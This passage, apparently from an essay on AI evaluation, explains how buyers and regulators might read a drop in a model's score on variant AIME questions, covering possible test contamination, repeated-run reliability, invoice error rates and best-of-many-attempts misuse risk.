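A buyer who sees a large drop on variants should stop using the original score to predict how the model will perform in practice. It may not matter much whether the drop comes from the model's familiarity with the original questions or from harder numbers in the variants, because the buyer's own questions will be new and their numbers won't be chosen for convenience. But the buyer does need to rule out faulty questions and failed runs, which aren't evidence of how the model will work in practice.

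The variant score also doesn't predict how well a model will do a buyer's work, unless that work resembles the test. A model that scores 56% on AIME variants won't necessarily get 44% of a company's invoices wrong. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* recommends checking each claim about a model against the evidence offered for it, including whether the test predicts real-world results. Cheng and colleagues don't test whether their gap predicts anything outside mathematics. The buyer would learn more by running the model several times on each of a few hundred invoices with known totals.

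Repeating the test also shows what kind of errors to expect. A model that processes 1,000 invoices a day with 98% accuracy makes about 20 mistakes a day. If they are all on invoices in one unusual format, staff can check that format by hand, but if they are scattered at random, someone has to check every invoice or accept the losses.

A regulator may treat a gap as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof that a developer trained on the test. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, confirming contamination requires the training data, which only the developer has. The regulator could ask when data collection ended, whether the developer searched the training data for the test questions, and how the model does on problems published later. It could also challenge an advertisement that presents a score on old public questions as a measure of general reasoning, since that claim needs evidence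 whatever caused the gap.

Whether ability or reliability matters more depends on the risk. If a model calculates medicine doses, the regulator needs to know how often it fails, not whether the best of several tries succeeds. If the concern is misuse, a low average score doesn't mean the model is safe. A model that finds a working software exploit once in 50 attempts is unreliable, but an attacker who can test each result has a 95% chance of finding one within about 150 independent attempts.
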